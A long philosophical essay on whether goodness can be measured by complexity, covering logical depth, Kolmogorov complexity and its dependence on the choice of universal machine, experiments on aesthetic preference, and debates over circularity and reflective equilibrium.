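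sbenthall also proposed replacing D with a weighted average of the running times of all the programs that could produce the universe. Continuing any process already present in humanity, including our moral reasoning, would then earn a little credit, even if it wasn't the fastest route to the result. But repeated hashing of h would earn credit as well. Some critics made the further objection that a complete enough description of humanity would already contain our values, so h would be doing most of the work.

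### Yudkowsky's argument against single principles

In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that people who try to derive all of morality from one principle rarely ask what that principle would actually recommend. His example is an enthusiast who wants to build a superintelligent machine that values only complexity. Asked what will happen to a mother's love for her children, the enthusiast says the machine will recognise how complex the relationship is and encourage it. Yudkowsky replies that a machine trying to maximise complexity would go on to check whether anything else was more complex.

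The same reply applies to the examples given by Vidal and Delahaye, who mostly start from things people already admire, such as symphonies and endangered species, and observe that these are complex. They don't check whether a warehouse of hashed data would be more complex. Of the things they praise, Bitcoin's blockchain is probably the closest to what a machine that maximised depth would build.

Yudkowsky also thinks that enthusiasts for complexity have their explanation backwards. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love matters only because it increases complexity, and that we should stop valuing it if it became simpler. Enthusiasts instead recommend complexity because it will make mothers love their children, which suggests that they care about the love. This is often true of enthusiasts, but it doesn't refute their theory. Anyone who tests a theory against cases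 will mention the cases it gets right. Utilitarians, for example, point out that their theory condemns slavery, and they may still believe that slavery is wrong only because of the suffering it causes.

Other theories also have strange maxima. A hedonist who maximised pleasure might fill the universe with orgasmium, and Randaly noted that some people would welcome a similar future of huge numbers of tiny happy beings. The hedonist can at least say that those beings enjoy it. Nobody exists in the universe of hashed data, so calling it the best possible world implies that a world can be excellent without being good for anyone.

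Someone who treats complexity as one good among several can avoid that conclusion by capping how much value complexity can add, so that no amount of hashing makes up for the loss of everyone alive. But to set the cap low enough to protect people, they would first have to decide how much people are worth.

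## Do people value complexity or things that happen to be complex?

Dmytry suggests that people's moral judgements follow an intuitive sense of complexity. This is a psychological claim, and the cases in which complexity rankings go wrong don't settle it, because people might follow such a sense most of the time and depart from it when they think about dying patients or guinea worms. The best experimental evidence concerns taste, which differs from moral judgement, since someone can dislike a painting and still think it would be wrong to burn it. But psychologists can vary the complexity of a picture while changing little else about it, which is hard to do with a person or a forest.

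### Liking and complexity

In the early 1970s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that people like moderately complex things best, because complexity arouses us and we enjoy moderate arousal. His hypothesis predicts that liking rises with complexity to a peak and then falls, forming an inverted U. According to *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords*, researchers have found this curve for pop, classical music and jazz, and for Caribbean, African and Indian music. In *Predictive coding in musical anhedonia*, a small study of rhythm, listeners took most pleasure in rhythms from the middle third of the complexity range. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.38, meaning that complexity accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in pleasure that other factors in the analysis didn't explain.

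This curve is an average, which can hide large differences between people. If everyone's tastes followed it, they would fit Hartshorne's view that a thing can be too complex to be beautiful. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) showed 30 people 144 grey patterns made of circles, squares, triangles or hexagons. Each person rated every pattern from 1 to 9, first for how much they liked it and later for how complex it looked. The average ratings formed an inverted U. But when a computer grouped the participants by their liking ratings, the best division was into two groups with opposite tastes. Liking fell as complexity rose among 20 people (a correlation of −0.79) and rose with complexity among the other 10 (0.87). These figures compare group averages, so individual ratings would follow complexity less closely.

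The split doesn't fully explain the inverted U. The average of two straight lines is another straight line, so at least one group's liking must have followed a curve. The sorting method always divides people into two or more groups, so we can't use it to determine whether there are two kinds of people or a continuous range of tastes.

In *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music*, Güçlütürk and van Lier (2019) found a similar division among 353 people who each rated 25 short song excerpts. Forty other people had already judged how complex the songs were. For 190 of the listeners, one standard deviation more complexity went with about 0.28 standard deviations more liking, and for the other 163 it went with about 0.26 less. Across all listeners, complexity had no significant linear or curved relationship with liking. The comparison unfairly favoured the two-group model over a single curve,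 because the researchers formed the groups from the same ratings they then used to fit the model. Even so, complexity explained only about 7 or 8 per cent of the variation in liking within each group. Results also depend on what people are asked to rate. Güçlütürk and van Lier mention an earlier study in which liking rose with complexity, ratings of beauty followed an inverted U, and ratings of pleasantness fell.

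Spehar and Wilde (2026), in *Individual Differences in Perceived Complexity, Visual Discomfort, and Preference*, tested 89 students with computer-generated images that ranged from rough and noisy to smooth. The type of image and its roughness explained 54.5 per cent of the variation in the students' complexity ratings, but only 4.6 per cent of the variation in how much they liked the images. As the images became smoother, and so looked less complex, liking rose for 53 students and fell for 36. Students tended to dislike images they found uncomfortable to look at, but their complexity ratings were not significantly related to how much they liked an image.

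Hutcheson's rule of uniformity amidst variety doesn't describe everyone's taste either. In *Social groups and polarization of aesthetic values from symmetry and complexity*, Mather, Aleem and colleagues (2023) asked 106 people to rate coloured patterns that varied in both symmetry and complexity. About 45 people liked symmetry and disliked most the patterns that were neither symmetrical nor complex, roughly as Hutcheson would have predicted. About 25 liked simplicity and disliked most the patterns that were both highly symmetrical and highly complex, which should be the most beautiful by his rule. The other 36 belonged to neither group. Hutcheson might object that the complexity in these patterns came from finer random speckles, which isn't the variety he meant.

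A similar objection applies to the other picture experiments, which did not measure organized complexity. Complexity ratings for the patterns of circles and squares had a correlation of 0.95 with the size of the compressed image file. Spehar and Wilde's students rated the images closest to pure noise as the most complex. Dmytry says we don't intuitively consider noise very complex, so either the students used the word in another sense or our intuition is less discerning than Dmytry supposes. People might still have a taste for logical depth that these experiments missed, but they couldn't recognize depth just by looking, since a page of digits with great logical depth can look exactly like a page of coin flips.

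### Concern for animals

In an example closer to morality, Dmytry's *Complexity based moral values* points out that many people find it less acceptable to eat animals with more complex behaviour, and least acceptable to eat humans, and that there are treaties against whaling. But animals with complex behaviour also seem more capable of suffering, so we need evidence that separates complexity from the capacity to suffer.

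In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) surveyed more than 2,000 people, who compared 13 characters, including a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a baby and a robot. Their answers fell along two dimensions: experience, which covers capacities such as pain, fear and pleasure, and agency, which covers capacities such as memory, planning and self-control. Babies, for example, scored high on experience and low on agency. People said it would be more painful to harm characters that scored higher on experience, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation with agency was much weaker. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 13 characters, and finding it painful to harm a character is not quite the same as thinking it wrong.

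Sytsma and Machery (2012) provide better evidence for Dmytry in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*. Their experiments suggest that people treat agency, understood as complexity of thought and way of life, as a reason for moral concern in addition to the capacity for pain and pleasure. In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) varied how intelligent an animal was said to be. People gave more moral standing to tapirs and to a made-up animal when these were described as more intelligent, but the description made no difference for pigs, which many of us eat. This is a problem for Dmytry's example, because people who chose what to eat by complexity of behaviour would avoid pork. The result for tapirs may also reflect an assumption that cleverer animals suffer more, rather than a concern for intelligence itself.

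Intelligence probably affects moral concern, along with the capacity to feel. But intelligence is a special kind of complexity, and people don't seem to extend the same concern to complexity in general. For example, people don't campaign to protect hurricanes, even though meteorologists admire their structure.

### Prime numbers and a pill

People may value something complex for a benefit that happens to require a lot of structure. The lens of the human eye, for example, needs thousands of layers of transparent cells to focus light. When it clouds over, a surgeon replaces it with a small piece of plastic, and the patient is delighted to see again and doesn't mind losing the original structure. A commenter replying to Dmytry applied this idea to happiness, arguing that when we wish someone happiness, we have particular sources of it in mind, and these are complicated only by coincidence.

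The commenter gave the example of somebody who is happy because the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars they saw on the way to work is prime. Seeing 10 red cars and 15 black ones would make them happy, because the divisor is 5, but seeing 12 and 18 would not, because the divisor is 6. The condition is complicated, but it has no connection with anything that matters in the person's life. If a complicated source were enough to make happiness worth having, this lack of connection shouldn't bother us.

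Dmytry answered that the condition is "laughably simple" compared with the image recognition that goes into enjoying a painting. This is true, but another commenter said it missed the point because the cars stood in for any arbitrary concept, however complex. A more complex example would be hard to write down, the commenter said, because English has short expressions only for the complex concepts we care about. Dmytry replied that if the concept were really complex, we would be happy that the person had found something so absorbing to do.

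The commenter next asked whether Dmytry would take a pill that made happiness depend on a hash function far more complex than whatever determines it now, and completely unrelated to it. Dmytry replied that hash functions are simple to compute and only hard to reverse, and that we would respect a person who spent their life breaking codes and enjoyed it. The commenter pointed out that a hash function doesn't have to be simple, and that a rule picked at random could be as complex as you like. But Dmytry doesn't count random things as complex, so the two were using different definitions. The commenter suspected that Dmytry's definition counted only the information that people find interesting, in which case complexity can't explain why we find things interesting.

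The codebreaker is a poor comparison because breaking codes takes skill and persistence, whereas the pill only makes joy arrive on some days and not on others. Dmytry is right that on some measures neither a hash function nor a random rule is complex, but we can change the pill to meet this objection. Suppose it follows the game answers, the very deep string that records who can win each position in a hard board game, and makes you happy on exactly the days when the next digit is a 1. That string is neither random nor quick to compute, yet it is hard to see why anyone would want the pill. A pill that made your brain work out the answers unconsciously would be no more tempting, which counts against a reply Dmytry could make, that the complex processing has to happen inside your own head, as it does when you look at a painting.

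### Do we care more about what we picture in detail?

Later in the discussion, Dmytry suggested that the complexity that affects our moral judgements may be the length of our mental descriptions. We picture strangers more abstractly than friends, and we care about them less. Dmytry's evolutionary explanation was that if our ancestors pictured relatives and fellow tribe members in more detail than outsiders, caring in proportion to detail would have been an easy way to favour their own group.

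Knowing more about people may make us care more about them, which would partly explain why a disaster moves us more once we have read about one of the victims. But caring must also lead to knowledge, because we pay attention to the people we already love and so learn more about them. The two don't always go together. Parents would risk their lives for a newborn they know almost nothing about, and a historian may study a tyrant for thirty years without coming to care about him.

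If Dmytry's suggestion is correct, it counts against basing moral value on complexity. The length of the description in my head depends on me as well as on the thing described, but my neighbour's life doesn't become more valuable when I get to know him.

### Learning as the attraction

Perhaps complex things attract us because we can learn from them. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, developed this idea into a theory of curiosity, art, science and humour. He imagines an observer who stores everything they perceive and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. The fewer bits an observer needs to encode some data, the more beautiful the data are to that observer. (In one sentence Schmidhuber writes that beauty is proportional to the number of bits, but his examples, such as short proofs and symmetrical faces, require the opposite.) Something beautiful can still be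 boring if we know it too well, so he defines interestingness as the rate at which beauty increases:

I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t.

Here D is the data, O(t) is the state of the observer at time t, B is beauty and I is interestingness. Suppose you need 1,000 bits to encode a new song on first hearing, 700 after a second hearing and 690 after a third. The second hearing saves 300 bits and the third only 10, so the song is becoming less interesting. A nursery rhyme you have known since childhood might take 50 bits every time, and a minute of radio static might take a million bits every time. Hearing either again saves no bits, so they are equally boring, although one is very simple and the other is random.

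This theory explains why tastes might follow an inverted U and why people disagree about where the peak is. Listeners have nothing left to learn from a very simple piece and can't yet learn anything from a bewildering one. Which pieces fall in between depends on what the listener already knows. Schmidhuber mentions that people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to appreciate Schönberg more. He therefore sees no need for the objectively ideal mixture of order and complexity that earlier theorists looked for.

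Some recent experiments fit the theory, though they don't test it directly. In *The association between liking, learning and creativity in music*, people learned an artificial musical grammar and then rated how pleasant short melodies were. On average they preferred final notes that were neither very likely nor very unlikely, but less creative participants preferred more predictable ones. *Uncertainty as a Gateway to Beauty* describes three studies in which uncertainty about an artwork tended to reduce people's liking for it, but became a source of pleasure when they worked out a meaning. But a viewer can find a meaning in a painting without describing the painting more briefly, so finding a meaning may not be compression.

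In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) now define interestingness as the progress an observer can expect to make, since we have to decide what to study before we know how much we will learn from it. In their mathematical model, the chance of a new breakthrough falls exponentially as the time since the last one grows. An object can therefore become less interesting while its complexity stays the same, because the observer has gone a long time without a breakthrough.

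If Schmidhuber is right, complex things attract us because they contain regularities we haven't yet discovered, and we enjoy discovering them. But his theory doesn't cover everything we value. He sets aside the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, and of a song that reminds someone of their first kiss. The theory also explains what we choose to look at next better than what we want to preserve. A caretaker who has worked in a cathedral for forty years may have nothing left to learn from it, but he would still strongly oppose its demolition.

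Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) gives a similar account of boredom, though it doesn't discuss compression. Except for basic activities like breathing and very general ones like thinking, an activity becomes boring when it no longer teaches us new insights. Yudkowsky holds that humans want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, and that other intelligent beings might not. A machine that wanted only paperclips would look for the most efficient way to make them and then keep using it. Schmidhuber argues that every intelligent system with goals should try to compress what it observes, because this helps it plan. Both could be right, since the paperclip machine would have a reason to keep learning only while learning led to more paperclips.

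In his reply to Schmidhuber, which he retells in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky described a device that encrypts regular data and then reveals the key. He was objecting to a proposed goal for machines, but the example also raises a problem for the theory of human interest. Every new key brings enormous progress by Schmidhuber's formula, yet a person would be bored by the tenth. *In Praise of Boredom* makes the same point about a video game, which doesn't become new because the pixels are a slightly different colour. Our interest must therefore depend on the kind of regularity we discover as well as on how many bits it saves.

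### Could goodness turn out to be complexity?

Even if the evidence had shown that everyone's moral judgements agreed perfectly with some complexity measure, it wouldn't follow that complexity makes things good. Two things that occur together can still be different. Almost every animal that has a heart also has kidneys, but the two organs do different jobs. Similarly, the things people value might be good for some other reason and all happen to need a complex structure. Everyone's judgements might also be wrong.

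A bolder theorist could claim that goodness and complexity are the same property, which would leave nothing to explain. Moore tried to rule out such claims in *Principia Ethica* with his open question argument. If "good" meant "complex", asking whether a complex thing is good would be like asking whether a complex thing is complex. But we can know exactly how complex a secret police force's card index is and still sensibly ask whether it is good, so the two words have different meanings. Moore thought the same argument would defeat any definition of "good", including definitions in terms of pleasure or desire.

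One weakness of the argument is that a correct definition need not be obvious. People used the word "circle" competently long before anyone defined a circle as the points at a fixed distance from a centre, and a child can sensibly wonder whether that definition is right. Naturalists, who believe that moral properties are part of the natural world, have the more important reply that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People knew what "water" meant for thousands of years, but what water is made of remained an open question until chemists discovered that it is H₂O. Perhaps goodness could turn out to be complexity in the same way.

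A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* ends an argument by saying that asking why boringness is bad is like asking why water is H₂O. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O. They could split it into two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen, and burn the hydrogen to get water back. The formula later helped explain why water boils at such a high temperature for so light a molecule. Someone who identifies goodness with complexity would similarly have to explain what we already know about goodness, such as why it gives us reasons to act and why pain is usually bad. Naturalists can also identify goodness with something other than complexity. Richard Boyd identified it with a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life.

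Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons doubt that the comparison with water works at all. They imagine a distant planet like ours where people's moral words track a different natural property. Suppose our use of "good" tracked happiness and theirs tracked complexity. If we met and argued about whether to eradicate the guinea worm, we would seem to disagree about what to do. By contrast, if their word "water" referred to a different liquid, we would soon realise we had been talking about different things. This suggests that "good" doesn't simply refer to whatever property guides our use of it. Naturalists can reply that our disagreement would be about which policy to adopt, which is possible even if our words refer to different properties.

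A complexity theorist can avoid this dispute by claiming only that complexity makes things good. A peach can be good because it is sweet, although "good" doesn't mean "sweet", and Moore had no objection to such claims. He argued that the greatest goods we know are the pleasures of friendship and the enjoyment of beautiful things. To support the claim about complexity, the theorist needs cases where complexity changes while everything else we care about stays the same. Cataract surgery comes close, since it replaces the eye's natural lens with a simpler plastic one, and the patient is happy with the replacement.

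## Is it circular to fit the measure to human judgements?

A commenter arguing with Dmytry about the happiness pill suspected that Dmytry's measure of complexity counted only "information that you find interesting", because otherwise random data could hardly score low. Dmytry replied that we don't care about the exact content of random data, so we reduce it to a label and a few statistics, like blurring a picture of noise.

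The commenter's argument was too quick, because coin flips have low logical depth and low effective complexity, and both can be defined without mentioning anyone's interests. But Dmytry's reply made the suspicion more plausible by explaining the low score in terms of what we care about. If a thing's complexity is the amount of information in it that we care about, then "people care about complex things" is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about people or value.

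### Three kinds of circularity

Someone who calls a complexity theory circular may be making any of three charges:

- Circular definition: the definition of complexity refers to value, interest or importance.
- Circular support: the only reason to accept the measure is that it agrees with the judgements it is supposed to justify.
- Emptiness: the theorist can adjust the measure to agree with any judgements at all.

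A wine critic who scores wines by how much they have of whatever matters in a wine is using a circular definition. If she scores them by acidity instead, a chemist can check her scores, but her argument for that measure is circular if it is only that the acidic wines are the ones she already likes. If she says that quality is acidity, except when it is sweetness or the age of the barrel, her theory is empty because she can use it to defend any list of favourites.

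Floridi's information ethics has a circular definition, because we can't recognise entropy in his sense without some view of what is good. Floridi and Sanders kept the theory from being empty by writing that view down in advance, since a fixed view implies that particular actions are wrong whether or not we like the result. Nozick's theory comes closer to being empty when he allows a theme's importance, or diversity outside a picture, to count towards organic unity.

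Dmytry could avoid a circular definition by no longer appealing to what we care about. *Meaningful Information* (Vitányi, 2006) separates an object's useful regularity from accidental information, much as effective complexity does, without relying on what anyone finds interesting. Noise would then score low for a reason that doesn't depend on human judgement. But Dmytry would have to choose which kinds of model to allow and accept the measure's other scores, including low ones for things people admire.

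### Choosing a measure for its results

The definition of logical depth isn't circular, which Vidal and Delahaye consider an advantage over information ethics. They call depth "purely syntactic and mathematical" and say that it doesn't need to refer to cognitive agents such as humans. Yet they also say that its definition "embeds two core values", the search for short programs and respect for what is hard to rebuild. Both descriptions can be correct, because the definition mentions only programs and running times, and the values are reasons to choose it.

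The charge of circular support is harder to answer. Vidal and Delahaye want to show that depth "encompasses and accommodates a wide range of existing values", and they point out that it recovers many values that other ethical theories accept. They also give reasons that don't depend on moral judgements, such as that depth has a precise definition and that the slow growth law agrees with the observation that complex organisms take a long time to evolve. But these reasons show at most that depth is a good measure of complexity. To argue that deep things are good, Vidal and Delahaye rely on the difficulty of rebuilding them, which depth doesn't reliably measure, and on agreement with values we already hold.

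They mention in passing that organized complexity could also be a descriptive notion that helps explain why an agent values certain things. For that purpose, fitting the measure to people's judgements would be no more suspicious than fitting a map to a coastline. It becomes suspicious when a theorist then says that the judgements are correct because they agree with the measure.

### Choosing what to measure

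A theorist who has chosen a measure of complexity still has to decide how to describe the thing being measured. In *Complexity based moral values*, Dmytry imagines a file that we can't in practice distinguish from random numbers. If we classify it as random numbers, its complexity is low. If somebody tells us it contains the encrypted works of Shakespeare, Dmytry says, we can assign it a higher complexity, although the file hasn't changed.

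Sometimes the new information only corrects a mistake. Suppose the works of Shakespeare take up 40 million bits and a good compression program reduces them to 10 million. Someone then encrypts the original text with a 256-bit key. A program containing the compressed text, the key and the encryption method can print the encrypted file, and it needs little more than 10 million bits. A truly random file of the same size would need about 40 million. The two files differ in complexity even if nobody without the key could find out, so learning that one of them is Shakespeare reveals something that was already true of it.

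But if the key is random and as long as the text, the encrypted file is also random on its own. For every text of that length, some key turns the file into that text, so one key gives *Hamlet* and another gives part of a telephone directory. If a file counts as Shakespeare because a suitable key exists, so does every random file of the right length. The file and the key actually used can score highly together, as in Bennett's example, but that score belongs to the pair. A theorist who gives it to the file alone is choosing the key because they admire Shakespeare.

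Another commenter on the post raised a similar problem about maximising a person's complexity by heating them. We don't think of the resulting hot gas as complex because we put all such clouds of gas into one class, which the commenter called "heat soup". The commenter pointed out that this choice is arbitrary, because we could contrive a complex class of heat soup flavours. Nobody could measure the position of every molecule, which gives us a reason to ignore the differences between the clouds that has nothing to do with value. But a patient person could map the grains in a small heap of sand, so someone who ignores the grains' positions needs a reason other than not caring about them.

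Human judgements can also enter a measure through a reference object. sbenthall's formulas for a future that preserves humanity depend on h, a description of humanity. Randaly objected that sbenthall had never explicitly defined h, although almost everything depended on it. Randaly added that if programmers could specify h, they could instruct the machine not to let h cease to exist, and the formula would add little. sbenthall replied that programmers wouldn't need to know which parts of h were valuable, because they could include everything that might be and somebody could look for the valuable parts later. Another commenter thought we could be certain that h included everything important only if it also included everything unimportant.

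sbenthall's approach does reduce the number of judgements that the programmers have to make, because they don't have to say what is good about human beings. They still have to decide to describe human beings. If they supplied a description of guinea worms instead, the formula would be just as mathematical, and the machine would try to make the future easy to compute from guinea worms. Nothing in the definition of depth settles which description they should supply.

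### Choosing the universal machine

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the universal machine, though the invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

*The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) sketches the proof, which uses the translators that let each machine run the other's programs. The constant is roughly the length of the longer translator, so it depends on the two machines but not on x.

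For long strings, then, the choice between two given machines usually makes little difference. But *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) explains that there are infinitely many complexities, depending on the machine, and that the choice is crucial for short strings. The theorem also assumes that we choose the machines first, and it then applies to every object. A moral theorist could instead look at the objects first and then choose a machine. For any finite list of objects and any ranking of them, there is a universal machine on which their Kolmogorov complexities have that ranking.

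To see why, let x₁, x₂, …, x_m be strings that describe the objects, in order from the lowest rank to the highest, and let U be an ordinary universal machine. We can build a new machine, V, with two rules:

- If the program is i − 1 zeros followed by a 1, where i is between 1 and m, print xᵢ.
- If the program starts with m zeros, remove them and run the rest on U.

V is universal, because it can run any of U's programs once we put m zeros in front. It has a program of i bits for xᵢ. Any program for xᵢ that uses the second rule has at least m bits, so it can't be shorter, and therefore K_V(xᵢ) = i. With four objects, the result is:

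| Object | Shortest program on V | Complexity on V |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket of sand | 1 | 1 bit |
| Ant | 01 | 2 bits |
| Dog | 001 | 3 bits |
| Person | 0001 | 4 bits |
| Anything else, y | 0000, then the shortest program for y on U | K_U(y) + 4 bits |

This ranking of the first four objects agrees perfectly with most people's judgements. Someone who valued sand above people could swap the first and fourth programs and get a ranking that agrees perfectly with their own judgements. Both machines are consistent with the invariance theorem. V's scores are never more than 4 bits above U's, but they can be far below U's, because a translator that lets U run V's programs must contain descriptions of all four objects, down to the position of every grain of sand.

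The agreement also holds only for the cases on the list. A second ant, which isn't on the list, needs four zeros followed by an ordinary program, so it scores higher than the person. This is an extreme case of overfitting, or matching the cases we already have at the expense of new ones.

We can do the same with logical depth by making V wait as many steps as we like before it prints each listed object. The special programs are so short that only they count towards the depth, unless the allowance b is large enough to admit ordinary programs. If someone fixes b in advance, we can still exclude the ordinary programs by putting more zeros in front of them. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett says that this allowance, his significance parameter, stabilises depth against small variations in the machine, but V is a large variation.

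A string's depth can also differ between machines that nobody rigged. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) says that some universal machines can output a string contained in their program in a fixed number of steps, however long the string is, while others always have to read it first. If b is large enough to allow programs that contain the string, its depth has a fixed limit on the first kind of machine but grows with its length on the second. Ay and colleagues say that depth depends on the machine "but not too much", and they adopt one machine by convention. That machine can simulate t steps of many other machines in c × t log t steps, where c is a constant. A computation of 10¹² steps would take about 40c times as many steps to simulate, since log t is about 40.

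### Is any machine natural?

Nobody would seriously propose V, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with it. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes Kolmogorov, who doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily. He thought that reasonable candidates would give complexities differing by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined for practical purposes.

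Bauwens and colleagues roughly estimate the figure at 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on how long a program has to be to translate one programming language into another. If *War and Peace* compresses to about 6 million bits, even 100,000 bits is less than 2 per cent of that. The choice between ordinary machines therefore won't affect whether the novel is more complex than a limerick. It could easily affect which of two limericks is more complex, since each compresses to only a few hundred bits.

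Several researchers have proposed specific machines. Leonid Levin designed one hoping to keep the differences small, but said that reducing them to a few bits would require a very explicit idea of "naturalness". Gregory Chaitin based another on the programming language LISP. Bauwens and colleagues think that nobody else has made essential use of either machine. They say that if everyone adopted the same machine, "x is simpler than y" would have an objective, though somewhat arbitrary, meaning.

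In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to define naturalness by how easily machines can imitate each other. He starts with an ordinary machine and a string of a million coin tosses, and builds an unnatural machine that prints this string when its program is 0. If the program starts with a 1, the unnatural machine ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The unnatural machine therefore needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate the unnatural one, because it has to be given the whole string.

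Müller therefore imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine. After reading each bit, the machine behaves like some other machine, as V behaves like U after reading four zeros. If this random walk spent a definite share of its time on each machine in the long run, natural machines should get larger shares, and we could use the shares as weights to average complexity over all machines. But he proved that no such shares exist for the set of all machines, because the walk can follow an endless chain of machines and never return. Some smaller sets do have them, but each has equally good rivals that give high probabilities to different strings.

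Müller traces the failure to the way we encode objects as strings. For example, we could describe a box of gas by listing the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and we could write the numbers in many different formats. Changing the encoding can change which states of the gas have short programs, just as changing the machine can. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail for this reason. His theorems cover only his own method, so this general conclusion is less certain, but any other method would still require a way to identify the right encoding.

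We could instead require that any acceptable machine have a short translator on some reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that we would still have to choose the reference machine. V looks contrived if the reference machine is U, but both are easy to imitate if it is V.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) connects the problem with a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. All the emeralds we have seen are both green and grue, so we need a reason to expect the next one to be green. Simplicity could be that reason, but whether "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue" depends on the language, and it isn't simpler in a language with a basic word for "grue". Similarly, on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine,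 a row of zeros that later changes to ones is simpler than a row that stays all zeros.

People who use Kolmogorov complexity to make predictions can reply that, in theory, predictions based on different machines almost surely converge as the data accumulate. Neth points out that this doesn't help in the short run, and that computable approximations to these predictions may never converge. A moral theorist can't rely on convergence at all, because if a museum and a seed bank are both on fire, we can't use more data to determine which machine should rank them.

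Some ways of choosing a machine would also build human judgements into the measure. Bauwens and colleagues suggest that large language models might help decide which outcomes are too simple to be due to chance, because their training data contain so much human experience. That would be useful for detecting cheating at cards, but if a theorist measured complexity by how many bits a language model needs to encode something, the score would depend partly on what people have chosen to write about.

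### Judgements as evidence

The best defence of fitting a measure to our judgements is that anyone who replaces a vague idea with an exact one has to do something similar. Rudolf Carnap called this process "explication", and wrote in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) that the new concept should be similar to the old one, but also exact, fruitful and as simple as possible. One of his examples was the replacement of "warm" by "temperature". To be useful, early thermometers had to roughly agree with people's sense of what was warm and what was cold. Yet the definition of temperature doesn't mention how anything feels, and we now use thermometers to correct our feelings. A tiled floor feels colder than a rug in the same room, but a thermometer shows that they are equally warm.

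A complexity theorist can similarly use a judgement as evidence for a measure without including it in the measure's definition. Suppose we adopt logical depth partly because we think people matter more than sand. The definition still mentions only programs and running times, and someone who rejected that judgement would get the same scores if they applied the definition correctly. This is a good reply to the charge that the definition is circular. By the same reasoning, V is a poor measure because its rules contain the ranking it is supposed to explain.

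Goodman answered the charge of circular support by arguing that not every circle is vicious. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he argued that we justify rules of inference by showing that they agree with the inferences we accept, and justify inferences by showing that they follow the rules. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. John Rawls applied this method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his version, we adjust our principles and considered judgements to each other until they cohere, a state he called "reflective equilibrium".

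A theorist who follows this method must sometimes change their judgements to fit the measure. Someone who had never thought about soil might learn how intricate its ecosystems are and begin to object to their destruction. The same person might keep the judgement that a dying patient should have morphine, and change the theory instead. Vidal and Delahaye follow their measure when they accept that it could favour totalitarian societies, so their theory is not empty. But when depth could conflict with the equal value of human lives, they keep the judgement that lives are equal and look for a way to accommodate it. The more often they do this, the less the measure adds to the judgements they started with.

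Critics of reflective equilibrium, such as R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt, doubt that coherence gives us any reason to trust the judgements we started with. A slave owner could make his principles and prejudices fully coherent. The comparison with temperature also has a weakness. Mercury and gas thermometers agree closely with each other, and temperature appears in laws about pressure and melting, so we could have discovered that our sense of hot and cold was misleading even if nobody had suspected it. Depth appears in the slow growth law, but that is a theorem about computation. We can't detect value except through our judgements, so we have no comparable check on the claim that depth measures value.

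A defender could compare depth with gravity. Falling apples are evidence for the law of gravity, and the law explains why apples fall, but this isn't a vicious circle. In the same way, our judgement that murder is wrong could support a complexity theory that explains why it is wrong. Critics can accept this and still deny that the theory makes the judgement more secure, since we were already sure about murder. We need help with cases where we have no firm judgement, such as whether to sacrifice a coral reef to save an ancient city. Measures that agree about murder may disagree about the reef.

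The circularity is especially awkward for Vidal and Delahaye because they want an ethics that extraterrestrials could adopt. If we choose logical depth because it agrees with human judgements, beings with different judgements would have an equally good reason to choose a different measure. They could agree with us about how much logical depth an object has without agreeing that depth matters morally.

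Defenders of complexity can fairly reply that other moral theories also rely on judgements. A utilitarian can't prove that suffering is bad. But most of us judge suffering itself to be bad as soon as we feel it, without comparing cases. Logical depth measures the running time of nearly shortest programs, and hardly anyone has a considered moral judgement about that, so the moral case for it depends almost entirely on how well its rankings of other things match our judgements.

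## How could a measure be chosen and tested fairly?

If the moral case for logical depth rests on how well its rankings match our judgements, a good match has to be hard to get by accident. A theorist who tries enough measures will find one that agrees with almost any short list of judgements. Researchers in other fields have ways to guard against this, but no procedure will help if no measure matches our judgements.

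### Does a matching measure have to exist?

If two acts are exactly alike in every non-moral respect, one can't be right and the other wrong. Philosophers call this supervenience. It implies that a list of every possible good thing, described down to the last atom, would separate the good from everything else without using any moral words. But this doesn't guarantee a measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), people on all sides of the debate about moral principles agree that such lists don't count as principles, because they are full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

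In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell pointed out that even if moral value supervenes on non-moral facts, there may be no way to group just the good things together in non-moral terms. This is now called the shapelessness thesis. Margaret Little illustrates it with cruelty. It may be cruel to kick a dog, to mock someone who is easily hurt or to forget a friend when sending out party invitations, while a doctor who causes pain with a spinal needle isn't cruel. Little sees no way to say what the cruel acts share without using the idea of cruelty. Complexity measures are defined only in terms of things like programs and running times, so if goodness is shapeless, every such measure will get some cases wrong.

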